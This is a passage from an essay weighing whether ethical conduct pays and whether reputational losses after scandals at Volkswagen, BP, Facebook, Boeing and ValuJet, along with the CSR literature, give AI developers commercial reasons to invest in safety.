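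Flammer's result is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it covers a narrow range of conduct. In a close vote, about half the votes favor the proposal, and shareholders have little reason to support a measure that would cost the company much of its income. The result suggests that some companies neglect cheap improvements that would pay for themselves.

### Selective results and unreliable ratings

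Journals may prefer positive findings, and researchers may not bother to submit other results. Orlitzky and colleagues calculated that it would take as many as 1,000 unpublished studies with no effect to overturn their conclusion. The link is therefore unlikely to be purely a product of selective publication, but the calculation does not show how much selection exaggerates it. Vishwanathan and colleagues ran several newer tests and found no sign of missing studies.

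The size of the reported correlation seems to vary with where a study was published. Orlitzky (2011), in *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations*, returned to the same 33,878 observations and found that correlations in economics, finance and accounting journals were about half as large as those in journals devoted to social issues in management. The two groups of journals may differ in the methods their researchers use as well as in the results they hope for. Rost and Ehrmann (2014) consider the belief that responsibility benefits everyone so popular that it needs unusually critical tests, and they quote a complaint from an earlier review that research had "largely focused on establishing a positive connection".

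Researchers can also get the answer they want without hiding a study. Berchicci and King began with six influential papers that reached conflicting conclusions, although all six used the same source of responsibility ratings and appeared in the same journal. They then ran all 3,200 combinations of the choices those papers had made, including the year-to-year versions. About half gave a significantly positive result. A researcher who tried a few reasonable methods and reported only the result they liked best would very probably report that ethical firms are more profitable.

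Disagreement among ESG ratings also weakens the evidence. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies' ESG records and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their scores. If the disagreement is random error, it makes the link between responsibility and profit look weaker than it is. The standard correction (dividing by the square root of 0.54) raises a correlation of 0.07 to about 0.10, which strengthens the case for responsibility only slightly.

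Other flaws in ratings favor a positive result. Orlitzky and colleagues found a stronger link with profit when they measured responsibility by a company's reputation for it than when they used other indicators. People who admire a successful company may assume that it is also responsible. An overall score can also hide the conduct that matters. The agency whose ratings Berchicci and King used gives points for strengths and deducts them for weaknesses in categories such as community relations, diversity and the environment. On such a scale, an AI developer could make up for weak safety testing with generous staff policies.

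### Profits and share returns

Orlitzky and colleagues found that ethical conduct had a stronger link with profits in company accounts than with measures based on share prices. Later work has not settled which link is stronger. Vishwanathan and colleagues found almost no difference between the two, and the direction of that difference depended on whether they held other company traits constant.

Returns to investors are a poor test of whether responsibility benefits a company financially. Suppose a company earns $10 a share every year and investors normally require a 10% return, so they pay $100 for a share. If they like the company's conduct enough to accept 9%, the price rises to about $111. The company benefits from its reputation because it can now raise money more cheaply, but anyone who buys at the higher price earns a lower return than on an ordinary share. Atz and colleagues offer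 a related explanation for the weak results in investor studies, that share prices may already include whatever responsibility is worth.

### Average and marginal returns

Even if responsibility caused all of the extra profit, more responsibility might not bring more profit. The studies mostly compare companies that do a lot with companies that do little, which gives an average return. A developer deciding whether to delay a release by another two months needs to know the marginal return, which is what that extra delay would bring in.

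The two can differ enormously, as in the earlier example of a $100 trillion disaster. The developer in that example spends $2.8 billion and cuts its own expected loss from $10 billion to $1.4 billion, a return of about three dollars for every dollar spent. Raising its spending to the adequate level would cost another $10 billion and save it only $1.4 billion more.

A researcher who compared this developer with a rival that spent nothing on safety would correctly conclude that the developer's safety spending was profitable, even though the developer would lose most of the next $10 billion it spent on safety.

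A company that seeks profit will keep spending on responsible conduct until the next dollar spent earns back only a dollar. If most companies do this, responsible conduct can have a good average return while small increases add almost nothing to profit. Berchicci and King found a positive link between responsible conduct and profit when comparing companies, but a negligible or negative one within the same company over time. Their findings fit this pattern, though their data do not prove that this is the reason.

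Some researchers think that returns rise again at high levels of responsibility. Barnett and Salomon (2012), one of the six papers that Berchicci and King examined, found a U-shaped relationship in which the least and most responsible companies did best. They argued that a company must build up trust before its good conduct earns much. If AI worked this way, a developer that did a moderate amount of safety work would spend money on it without earning much back, while unusually thorough work might be profitable. But when Berchicci and King applied the same method to their own, longer run of data, a typical company's profits fell slightly as its responsibility rose.

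### Reputation, risk and staff

Defenders of responsible business reply that its main benefits are steadier income and more committed staff, which year-to-year profits may not reflect. Vishwanathan and colleagues tested four ways responsibility might raise profits. It might improve the company's public reputation, lower its risk, make it more innovative, or win active support from staff, customers, lenders and others who already deal with it.

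The estimated contribution of each route is the product of two links. The link between responsibility and reputation was 0.10, and the link between reputation and financial performance was 0.05, so the route through reputation contributed 0.005. Lower risk and innovation each contributed about 0.004, and support from existing partners contributed 0.002. Together, the four routes explained 20% of the connection between responsibility and profit. Public reputation alone explained about 7%, and public reputation and partner support together explained about 9%.

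Even these estimates may overstate the role of reputation. Some of the underlying studies measured reputation by a company's advertising spending or the number of public relations staff it employed. When Vishwanathan and colleagues used only studies that followed companies over time, they still found support for the other three routes but not for the one through reputation, though they thought the smaller sample might be the reason.

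The evidence on risk is better. Atz and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 company studies on risk management (85%) reported a financial benefit, compared with 58% of the other company studies they classified. Studies of corporate bonds are a useful check, because lenders gain nothing from unusually high profits but can lose everything if the company fails. Friede and colleagues counted 36 such studies, of which 23 found a benefit from responsibility and none found harm. Atz and colleagues also cite evidence that funds holding responsible companies lost less in some past crises, and that bad news about a company's conduct moves its share price more than good news does.

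This probably applies to AI developers. A developer that tests its models well should face fewer lawsuits, outages and angry customers, and its lenders should value that. But these studies usually measure risk by how much a company's profits or share price fluctuate. A company could run a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe every year for decades without any effect on that measure.

The evidence on staff is mixed. Friede and colleagues list two meta-analyses that found correlations of 0.15 and 0.17 between financial performance and human capital (the skills of a company's workers and how well it manages them). These correlations are among the stronger ones in this literature, but they show that good staff are valuable, not that ethical conduct attracts them. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite research in which companies with better responsibility ratings appealed more to job seekers. Yet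 they found a correlation of only 0.05 between profit and responsible conduct toward employees, slightly below the average for all responsible conduct.

Frontier developers could be an exception. They compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom have strong opinions about safety, and losing a few of them could cost more than a large advertising campaign. The risk of losing them would give a developer a good reason to do the safety work that its researchers value and can see. An average over thousands of ordinary companies would not reveal this effect.

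### What the studies leave out about AI safety

Most of the conduct in these studies costs little compared with a company's income. Vishwanathan and colleagues give examples such as charitable donations, family-friendly policies, waste reduction and voluntary reports. An AI developer's nearest equivalents are publishing a safety framework, paying outside testers or funding some academic research, and the evidence modestly supports the idea that these pay for themselves. Nothing on the list closely resembles giving up a market or holding back a finished model. Companies that lost money by making sacrifices that large may also have shrunk or closed, which would leave few for researchers to study.

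A company can also earn the benefit without doing much good. Vishwanathan and colleagues say that conduct only has to be visible to a wide audience to improve a company's reputation. They add that researchers have mostly ignored whether CSR helps the people it is supposed to help. CSR could therefore correlate with profit even if safety work reassures customers but prevents few accidents.

The link between ethics and profit may have weakened since 1998, which also matters for the race to the top, in which careful developers hope that rivals will copy them. If customers reward a developer for being safer than others, that reward shrinks as the others catch up. The developer's disadvantage against less careful rivals also shrinks, so widespread copying could still make safety work easier to afford. Developers would then be paying for safety because their rivals had accepted the same costs,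 and any one of them could gain by quietly cutting back.

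## How much value firms lose when misconduct becomes known

Share prices measure the value of a good name more directly than comparisons between responsible companies and others, which can't easily separate reputation from everything else that makes a company profitable. When news of misconduct breaks, investors revise their forecasts of the company's future earnings, and its share price moves within days. Economists take the fall in the company's market value, subtract fines and other bills it will have to pay, and treat the rest as the cost of its damaged reputation.

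They have found large reputational penalties for companies that cheated customers or investors, and little or none for companies that harmed outsiders.

### How to measure a damaged reputation

A share price can fall because the whole market is falling, so economists use an *event study*, which subtracts the movement they would have expected from the market. Suppose a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% the market moves. If it falls 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, the news has cost shareholders about 3.2%. This *abnormal return* is

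R − (α + β·R_m)

where R is the share's return (−2% here), R_m is the market's return (1%), β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market (1.2) and α is its average daily drift, which is normally close to zero.

Part of the fall reflects fines, damages and repairs. After accounting fraud, another part corrects a price that was false to begin with. Suppose a company's accounts show assets of $100, and investors value such companies at 1.5 times their assets, or $150. If managers invent another $10 of assets, the price rises to $165. When the truth comes out it should return to $150, even if nobody thinks any worse of the company. The *residual method* subtracts all of these:

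reputational penalty = fall in market value − fines and damages − repairs − correction of the false price

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied this method to American companies that federal authorities pursued for false accounts. Their sample covers all 585 cases that began between 1978 and 2002. On average, a company lost 38% of its market value over the announcements about its case. For the 384 companies with enough data, the losses totaled $152.5 billion.

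| Part of the loss | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the false price | $37.4 billion | 24.5% |
| Fines and lawsuit settlements | $13.6 billion | 8.8% |
| Lost reputation | $101.5 billion | 66.6% |

The table shows shares of the total dollar loss, so large companies count for much more than small ones. The 38% is an average that counts every company equally, so the shares don't apply to it. These companies lost $2.71 in reputation for each dollar by which they had inflated their value.

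The residual overstates the reputational loss by including some costs unrelated to trust, such as the time managers spend on the investigation. But Karpoff and colleagues lowered the estimate by treating large write-offs as corrections even when the write-offs might have had innocent causes. The estimate also misses some losses because 190 of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended. On balance, the true reputational loss is probably larger than the estimate. Companies that relied more on promises no court would enforce had larger reputational losses, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts.

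An earlier study by Karpoff and Lott found similar results for corporate fraud in general. According to a University of Washington article, the average company lost $60.8 million in share value, and legal costs accounted for only 5.5% of that loss.

Ordinary lawsuits seem to do less damage than these serious offenses, since a large study by Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) found smaller reputational losses from lawsuits than earlier research had.

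The penalty also falls only on companies that get caught. Karpoff and colleagues roughly estimated the chance of being caught at about 40%, by comparing their 585 cases with the 1,455 times that companies corrected their published accounts in the same years. But VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets* cites an estimate that about 15% of companies commit fraud in any given year, while the authorities opened cases against only 0.32% of listed companies a year. Those figures imply a chance of about 2%, which is also unreliable because they use different definitions of fraud. The true chance is therefore very uncertain, and a penalty large enough to deter misconduct if the chance is 40% may be too small if it is 2%.

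### When passengers die

Air crashes are a closer parallel to AI accidents than false financial statements are. The victims are mostly customers, crashes are widely reported, and official investigators determine who was at fault. If the threat of reputational loss can make firms pay for physical safety in any industry, it should do so in aviation.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that an airline's shares fell significantly after crashes that were its fault, such as those caused by pilot error, but not after crashes for which it was blameless. Investors were therefore reacting to evidence of carelessness and not just to the cost of a lost plane. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that aircraft makers lost an average of $21.3 million in value after fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, more than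 lawsuits and regulation seemed to explain. Aircraft makers sell to airlines rather than to passengers, and an AI developer that sells through other companies is in a similar position.

The falls in value are modest, however. Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025) describes a study of 138 accidents between 1962 and 2003, which found that airlines' shares fell by around 2.8% on the first full day after a major crash. Another study, of 783 accidents, found that only 2% to 3% were serious enough to hurt an airline financially. This counts against the idea that customers learn how careful a company is from its small failures, because investors evidently expect most of them to cost an airline very little.

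Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, conclude that even the large falls in airline share prices do not directly motivate airlines to be safer. They attribute these falls to investors' use of the shares for short-term trading.

An airline also needs money to act on any incentive it has to improve safety. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that when an airline's operating margin rose by five percentage points, its fatal accident rate was more than 15% lower the following year. The link seemed strongest for small and mid-size airlines. This supports the worry that airlines with thin margins skimp on safety, although accident rates for large American carriers kept falling after 1978, when the government stopped controlling routes and fares but kept regulating safety.

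### When the victims are outsiders

In 1986 a storage tank owned by the energy company Kerr-McGee ruptured and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma. People living nearby sued. Most of them had presumably never bought anything from the company.

*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) covers 283 cases of alleged environmental violations. When the *Wall Street Journal* first reported an alleged violation, the company's shares fell by 1.58% on average. The average fine or damage award was $9.4 million, and the average cost of cleaning up or complying with the law was $60 million. These legal costs were about as large as the fall in share value, so almost none of the fall could be attributed to reputation.

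Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly reached the same conclusion from more cases in the published successor to that paper, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). The figures here come from a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with known fines or damages for 148. Share values fell by 1.69% on first reports of an allegation. Among cases with penalty data, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the share price fell by 0.62%. When the researchers left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, legal costs did not explain about a fifth of the fall, but that share was too small to distinguish from zero. Companies with larger eventual fines had larger falls, but the type of environmental harm made no clear difference.

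Mirova points out that the data end before social media and the growth of sustainable investing, either of which might have made investors care more about pollution. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, tested this by confirming the original result on the original data and then applying the same method to more recent violations. Share prices fell less after the newer violations, and the average reputational penalty was still indistinguishable from zero. Fines had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying them, so they had not made up for the lack of a measurable reputational penalty.

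Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides who gets hurt, so a difference in the losses that follow them may have other causes. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, compared both kinds of victim under a single system of financial regulation. Between 2001 and 2011, British regulators usually announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty. Investors therefore learned of the offense and the fine on the same day, and the researchers did not have to guess what fine investors expected. Of 341 cases, they kept the 40 that involved a listed company and showed no sign of a leak or other news that could distort the result.

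Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss averaged about nine times the fine. All of it came from the 26 cases in which the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products. These companies lost 2.62% of their market value over three days. For a company worth £1 billion, that is £26 million. Fines and compensation account for £3 million of this, and reputation for £23 million. In the 14 cases in which the victims were neither customers nor investors, share prices rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24%, even though the fines were slightly larger relative to the companies' value.

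Armour and colleagues did not find larger falls after offenses that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, than after lapses such as weak protection of customers' confidential information. This suggests that the falls did not simply reflect the loss of profits from misconduct.

The 14 cases are weak evidence about disasters. Seven were failures to report transactions and four were breaches of money laundering rules, offenses with no visible victims. The environmental studies are more convincing because they include poisoned rivers and a cloud of radioactive gas.

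### Why customers react to some harms and not others

For a firm to lose value this way, most of its customers only need to act to protect themselves. A saver who learns that a bank has misled its customers moves their money for fear of being next. A lender who can no longer trust a company's accounts charges more to cover the risk. Together, such reactions can cost a company far more than a fine would, even if nobody wants to punish it.

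When a company harms outsiders, its customers have nothing to protect themselves from. In a 1999 paper, Karpoff and colleagues imagined an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream lose their catch, but they don't buy electroplating. The company's customers still get metal as good as before, so they would be switching suppliers, and perhaps paying more, only for the fishermen's sake.

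The same paper lists ways a company might still lose business after harming outsiders. Customers who care about the environment might organize a boycott, and communities might resist a polluter's next plant. A company that falsifies its pollution records might also lie about its products, so even selfish customers have a reason to worry. This last possibility seems the most dependable because it relies on customers' own interests, but the penalty then depends on what the misconduct reveals about the company, not on how many people it hurt.

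The older studies found that share prices fell after companies harmed outsiders, but concluded that reputation mattered little because legal costs were large enough to explain the falls. Later findings of similar falls don't by themselves contradict that conclusion. Flammer (2013) found that share prices fell on news of companies harming the environment and rose on news of environmental initiatives. A master's thesis by Charfi found that American companies' shares fell after environmental violations, particularly when the penalties were high, as one would expect if investors were mainly pricing in the penalties. For now, the replication by Brady and colleagues is the better guide, though an average near zero could still include a few companies with large losses.

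The residual method also has a more basic limitation. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that legal and reputational penalties are not independent, because people judge an offender partly by the penalty it risked. A company that pollutes despite the threat of a ruinous fine looks more reckless than one that pollutes where the fine is trivial. Subtracting the fine therefore doesn't show how the market would have reacted without one.

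Regulators also did much to uncover the misconduct and make the allegations credible. Every case in the American accounting study and the British study involved an official enforcement action. The large reputational penalties in those studies reflect the combined effect of markets and regulators, so they are poor evidence of how much markets alone would penalize firms.

### Sorting AI harms by victim

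If AI follows the same pattern, the damage to a developer's reputation will depend more on whom its model harms than on how much harm it does.

| Who gets hurt | Example | What the victim can do | Likely reputational penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A chatbot leaks private conversations | Cancel the subscription | Substantial, if users notice |
| Business customer | A coding agent deletes a company's records | Switch developers and warn others | Substantial, and the most reliable |
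| Outsider | A criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital | Sue, or complain to a regulator | Small, apart from legal costs |
| Everyone | A model helps someone start a pandemic | Very little | Small beforehand, and too late afterwards |

Business customers should discipline a developer most effectively, because they spend a lot, keep records of what goes wrong and have contracts to renew. Individual users can leave just as easily, but they may never learn that a model gave them bad medical advice, and some may be too attached to a chatbot to give it up even when it harms them.

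The British figures give a rough idea of how much safety work reputational losses could justify. Suppose a scandal would cost a $100 billion developer 2.31% of its value in lost reputation, or about $2.3 billion. That percentage is the average for companies that wronged customers or investors. Safety work that cut the yearly chance of such a scandal from 10% to 5% would then be worth about $115 million a year to the developer. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, since AI developers differ from British financial firms and larger companies in the study tended to lose a smaller share of their value. If the same work protected only people who were neither customers nor investors, the developer would gain little beyond avoiding fines and lawsuits.

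Harm to outsiders should reduce a developer's value more when it also alarms customers. If thieves steal a model and use it to attack hospitals, business customers may wonder whether their own data is safe with the developer, and some will leave. If a paying subscriber uses the model to attack the same hospitals, the hospitals suffer just as much, but customers learn much less about their own risk. If the pattern holds, developers will have a stronger commercial reason to prevent theft than to prevent misuse by subscribers.

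The studies suggest that customers discipline a company by protecting themselves, but changing suppliers gives them almost no protection from a disaster that would hurt everyone, including them. A bank that moves from a careless developer to a careful one reduces its own risk of a data leak. Its risk from a pandemic stays almost the same, because the careless developer still has its other customers.

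## Scandals in other industries and what customers did afterwards

Share prices show what investors expect a scandal to cost, but following individual companies for several years afterwards helps show whether customers leave. Volkswagen, BP, Facebook and Boeing all kept most of their customers, while the American airline ValuJet did so badly that it dropped its name.

These five cases are not a random sample. People remember scandals at large companies, which are also the companies best able to survive them. Few remember the small firms that customers abandoned, and undiscovered misconduct can't be studied. The five cases can show why customers leave or stay, but not how often each happens.

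### Volkswagen's emissions software

For about seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American law allowed. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The pollution harmed anyone who breathed it. Owners also lost out, because they had paid for clean cars and the ones they got were now hard to resell. But the cars drove as well as ever.

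Researchers and regulators, rather than customers, uncovered Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road and published the puzzling results in 2014. American regulators then pressed the company for an explanation for more than a year, until it admitted to the cheating software in September 2015.

Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days and took roughly two years to recover. Its customers reacted much less. In 2016, the first full year after the scandal broke, the group delivered 10.3 million vehicles, a record at the time, and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. American sales of the Volkswagen brand fell by about 8% that year, but the company had also stopped selling diesels there, so the fall doesn't show how many buyers the scandal put off.

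The Volkswagen scandal may also have hurt other German carmakers. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) compared these carmakers' American sales before and after the scandal with those of other manufacturers, and also estimated how much buyers valued each car. It found that buyers valued the German carmakers' cars $2,057 less on average, which reduced their annual sales by 34.6%. An earlier version put the overall loss to BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart at about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion. Most of this loss came from damage to their reputation. A general move away from diesel added to it, and customers who switched from Volkswagen to its German rivals offset part of it.

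These figures depend heavily on estimates of what the companies would have sold without the scandal. BMW's actual American sales fell by only about 10% in 2016, and Mercedes-Benz's barely changed. But even a much smaller effect would support the theory that careful firms can suffer for a careless competitor's conduct. Buyers' suspicions may also have been reasonable, since the maker of Mercedes-Benz agreed in 2020 to pay $1.5 billion to settle allegations in the United States about its own diesels.

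Courts and regulators did most to change Volkswagen's conduct. The company pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States, accepted an independent monitor for three years and spent more than €30 billion worldwide, largely on fines, compensation and buying back or repairing cars. The American settlement also required it to spend $2 billion promoting electric vehicles, mainly by building charging stations.

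### BP after Deepwater Horizon

Between 2000 and 2008, BP advertised itself as "Beyond Petroleum". By the end of the campaign, a third of people in one survey considered it a green brand, and they ranked it the greenest of the major oil companies. Drivers could not check how carefully it ran its wells.

In April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and about 206 million gallons of oil escaped over the following months. Most of the victims, such as fishermen and hotel owners, were harmed because they lived or worked along the coast, not because they bought gasoline. Television showed the oil pouring out, so nobody had to uncover the disaster. A national commission later traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and its contractors, and found that many of their risky decisions had saved them time and money.

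*Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014) measured how drivers reacted. It tracked prices at 5,526 American filling stations in 2009 and 2010 and compared BP stations with stations in areas where BP had none. Its sales data came from purchases with fleet cards, which businesses and local governments give to their drivers.

In May 2010, the price at BP stations fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to other stations, about 18% of the usual retail margin of 16.3 cents. The price gap then mostly closed, but sales recovered more slowly. They were 4.2% lower in May, 7.5% lower in June and still 4.8% lower in December, when the data end. Google searches for "oil spill" peaked in early June, at about the same time as the reaction in prices and sales.

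The result is striking because drivers were not protecting themselves, and no single driver's purchases could affect the company. Barrage and colleagues compare such boycotts to voting, which people do even though a single vote almost never changes the outcome.

But the reaction was small compared with the harm. Over the five months before engineers sealed the well, prices at BP stations were 1.1 cents a gallon lower on average and sales were 4.2% lower. If the stations sold 15 billion gallons a year, roughly a tenth of all the gasoline Americans bought, they would have lost about $110 million. BP agreed to pay $4 billion to settle the criminal case alone, and the spill eventually cost it about $65 billion. Independent dealers own or lease most filling stations, so they probably bore some of the $110 million loss.

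Advertising also softened the reaction. Cities where BP had advertised more might have differed in other ways, so Barrage and colleagues used variation caused by elections, when political advertisements leave less airtime for others. They estimated that an extra $3.6 million of BP advertising in an area before the spill reduced the fall in price by 1.44 cents, nearly cancelling it. BP's share of filling stations fell by about 6% in areas with little earlier advertising, but did not noticeably fall elsewhere. If customers treat a green image as evidence that an accident was bad luck, a company can protect its reputation more cheaply by advertising than by running its wells safely.

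BP's shares lost about half their value within ten weeks of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Scimex's *Largest marine oil spill in history didn't harm BP’s long-term stock market* describes a study that compared BP with a "synthetic brand", an estimate of how the company would have done without the spill. BP's reputation fell to half the estimated level and was still impaired in 2017. Its share returns were not significantly worse than estimated, either one to two years after the spill or two to seven years after it. Those periods leave out the first year, so normal returns in them don't prove that shareholders recovered their losses. The study also found no damage to other oil companies, in contrast to the findings for German carmakers.

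The American government was the most consequential customer BP lost. It barred the company from new federal contracts in 2012 and lifted the ban in 2014, after BP had accepted outside auditors of its safety and ethics. Regulators also tightened the offshore drilling rules for BP and its competitors.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

Facebook used to let outside apps collect data about a user's friends as well as the user. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz that gathered data on up to 87 million people. The quiz's maker passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015 and demanded that the data be deleted, but did not tell the people concerned.

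The Facebook data leak became a scandal in March 2018, when a former employee of the consultancy Cambridge Analytica described the operation to *The New York Times* and *The Observer*. The victims were Facebook's users, who don't pay for the service. Facebook's revenue comes from advertisers, who lost nothing in the leak and rely on Facebook knowing a lot about its users.

In a Pew Research Center survey a few months later, 26% of American users said they had deleted the Facebook app from their phones in the past year, and 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more. But daily users in the United States and Canada held steady at about 185 million throughout 2018, and monthly users worldwide rose from 2.1 billion at the end of 2017 to 2.3 billion a year later. Facebook's revenue grew by 37% in 2018 and by another 27% in 2019. Leaving meant losing touch with friends who stayed,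 and Facebook owned two of the most obvious alternatives, Instagram and WhatsApp.

Facebook's shares fell by about 18% in ten days and recovered within two months. They fell by 19% in one day that July, after the company forecast slower growth and higher costs, including more spending on security. The scandal may have indirectly caused part of that loss.

In July 2019, when newspapers reported that the Federal Trade Commission had approved a fine of about $5 billion, Facebook's share price rose by nearly 2%. The company had warned investors months earlier to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the rise doesn't mean that they thought the sum trivial, though it was only about a month's revenue. The settlement also required Facebook to set up a privacy committee of independent directors, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify regularly that the company was complying.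 Facebook had already restricted apps' access to data in the weeks after the story broke, so bad publicity seems to have changed some of its conduct even though few users left.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing equipped its 737 MAX airliner with software that could push the nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. It left the software out of the pilots' manuals and later admitted that its employees had deceived the US Federal Aviation Administration about how the software worked. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A jury has since awarded $29 million to the family of one victim of the second crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

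Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash, and investigators then documented what Boeing had concealed. Boeing's shares fell by 11% in the two trading days after the crash. At the end of 2025 they were still far below their pre-crash price, although the pandemic, later manufacturing faults and heavy debt account for much of the difference.

Airlines canceled hundreds of Boeing orders in 2020, when the pandemic had also left them short of passengers. In autumn 2021, Boeing still had over 4,100 airliners on order, worth $290 billion (AviTrader, 2021). Two years later it had over 5,100, after a quarter in which Ryanair ordered 150 of the largest MAX model (AviTrader, 2023). By September 2026 the backlog had reached 6,300 aircraft and a record $612 billion, according to CAPA's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026*. Ethiopian Airlines, which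 had operated the flight that crashed in 2019, was one of that quarter's buyers.

Demand has remained strong since. In *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October*, Catchpole (2026) reported 165 new orders that month, 150 of them for the MAX, and no cancellations. It was Boeing's best October since 1997.

Airlines had little choice because only Airbus sells comparable jets in large numbers, and it had sold most of its production years ahead. An airline that switched would have had to wait for aircraft and retrain its pilots. Passengers could have pressed airlines to switch, but they usually pick a flight by price and time, and an airline can change the aircraft after they book.

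The backlog also makes Boeing look healthier than it is. It doesn't show what discounts airlines obtained. Boeing delivered 524 jets in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 621 for Airbus, and reported a net loss of $551 million for the first nine months. The crashes and the grounding were very costly, but they did not drive most airlines away.

The FAA had more direct control over Boeing's conduct than any airline did. It required new software and pilot training before the MAX could fly again, and it took over the final safety check of each new aircraft. The Independent reported that the FAA handed these checks back to Boeing in September 2025, more than six years after the crashes. After a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 a month. Boeing needed the FAA's agreement to raise the rate to 42, and Boeing (2025) announced the increase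 that October.

A judge dropped the criminal case against Boeing at the government's request while disagreeing with the decision, as Wicho (2025) reported on the Spanish blog Microsiervos. Another court dismissed a lawsuit that sought to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for the problems behind the 2024 accident, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

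### ValuJet, an airline that lost its name

ValuJet was a low-fare airline based in Atlanta that grew from two aircraft in 1993 to about 50 in early 1996. It kept costs down partly by contracting out its maintenance. Passengers could not judge that work, and they didn't know that FAA staff had suggested in February 1996 that the airline be made to requalify for its license.

In May 1996, a ValuJet flight caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The plane was carrying oxygen generators as cargo, which become extremely hot when they go off, and a contractor had packed them without the required safety caps. The crash made the danger obvious at once. Federal investigators later blamed the contractor, ValuJet's poor supervision and the FAA's failure to require fire protection in that type of cargo hold.

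ValuJet's shares fell by more than a fifth on the first trading day after the crash. The airline halved its schedule while inspectors examined its planes, and in June 1996 the FAA grounded it until the end of September. ValuJet had made a profit of $68 million in 1995. It lost about $41 million in 1996 and more than twice as much in 1997, even though it had resumed flying with fares as low as $19. In 1997 it merged with AirTran, a smaller airline, and took its name.

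The grounding explains much of the loss in 1996 and some of the loss in 1997, because ValuJet could add aircraft back only gradually. But a company doesn't normally drop a name that millions of people know unless the name is driving them away. In Klein and Leffler's terms, ValuJet lost the asset that was supposed to guarantee its good behavior. Its owners didn't lose everything, though, since the airline became profitable again under the new name and Southwest Airlines bought it in 2011.

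### When customers leave

Customers seem most likely to leave when they can see the harm, it threatens them personally, they have an easy alternative and they remember the scandal. Five cases are too few to determine how much each condition matters.

| Company | Main victims | How easily customers could switch | What customers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | People who breathed the fumes, and owners | Easily, at the next purchase | Bought a record number of vehicles the next year |
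| BP | Workers and people on the coast | Very easily | Bought up to 7.5% less for some months |
| Facebook | Users, who do not pay | With difficulty | Kept using it, while advertisers spent more |
| Boeing | Passengers, crews and airlines | With great difficulty | Canceled many orders, then ordered more |
| ValuJet | Passengers and crew | Very easily | Probably stayed away until it changed its name |

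Comparing ValuJet with Boeing suggests that customers are more likely to leave after a scandal if they can easily switch. Both companies' failures killed passengers, but a traveler in Atlanta could book with Delta the same afternoon, while an airline might wait years for an Airbus. Personal danger seems to matter too, because BP's customers could switch even more easily than ValuJet's, but most didn't.

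Customers can also react only to harm they know about, and they often depend on someone else to reveal it. Volkswagen's customers drove their cars for years without knowing about the excess emissions, and Facebook's users could not see where their data had gone. They found out only because of the researchers and the former employee.

Customers' attention fades quickly, which helps large companies most. BP could afford to wait until drivers lost interest, but a small airline with falling income could not wait long. ValuJet recovered under another name, which suggests that customers may punish a brand without following what happens to its staff and aircraft.

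A frontier developer's business customers can often switch models within weeks, as long as several developers offer models of similar quality. If a model injured those customers, the developer could lose them as ValuJet lost its passengers. If it injured strangers, BP is the better comparison, and the developer might lose a few percent of its sales for some months. If one developer moved far ahead of the others, switching would become much harder, and its customers might stay, as Boeing's did.

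Strong regulators may also help explain why customers stay. Many passengers were willing to board a 737 MAX in 2021 because the FAA had examined it for 20 months, and they might have avoided it for longer if they had had only Boeing's word that it was safe. The small customer losses in these cases therefore don't prove that losses would have been as small without regulators. Official approval isn't always enough, though. ValuJet abandoned its name a year after the FAA cleared it to fly.

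## Whether voluntary labels last

In most of these scandals, customers learned of the danger only after an accident or an exposé. A *voluntary label* is meant to inform them earlier. A firm may display it if the firm meets a standard that the law doesn't require. In principle, a trusted label would let a careful AI developer charge for precautions that customers can't judge for themselves.

Shoppers respond to labels, but they may keep responding after a label has stopped meaning much. A label can therefore last for years without improving the conduct it certifies.

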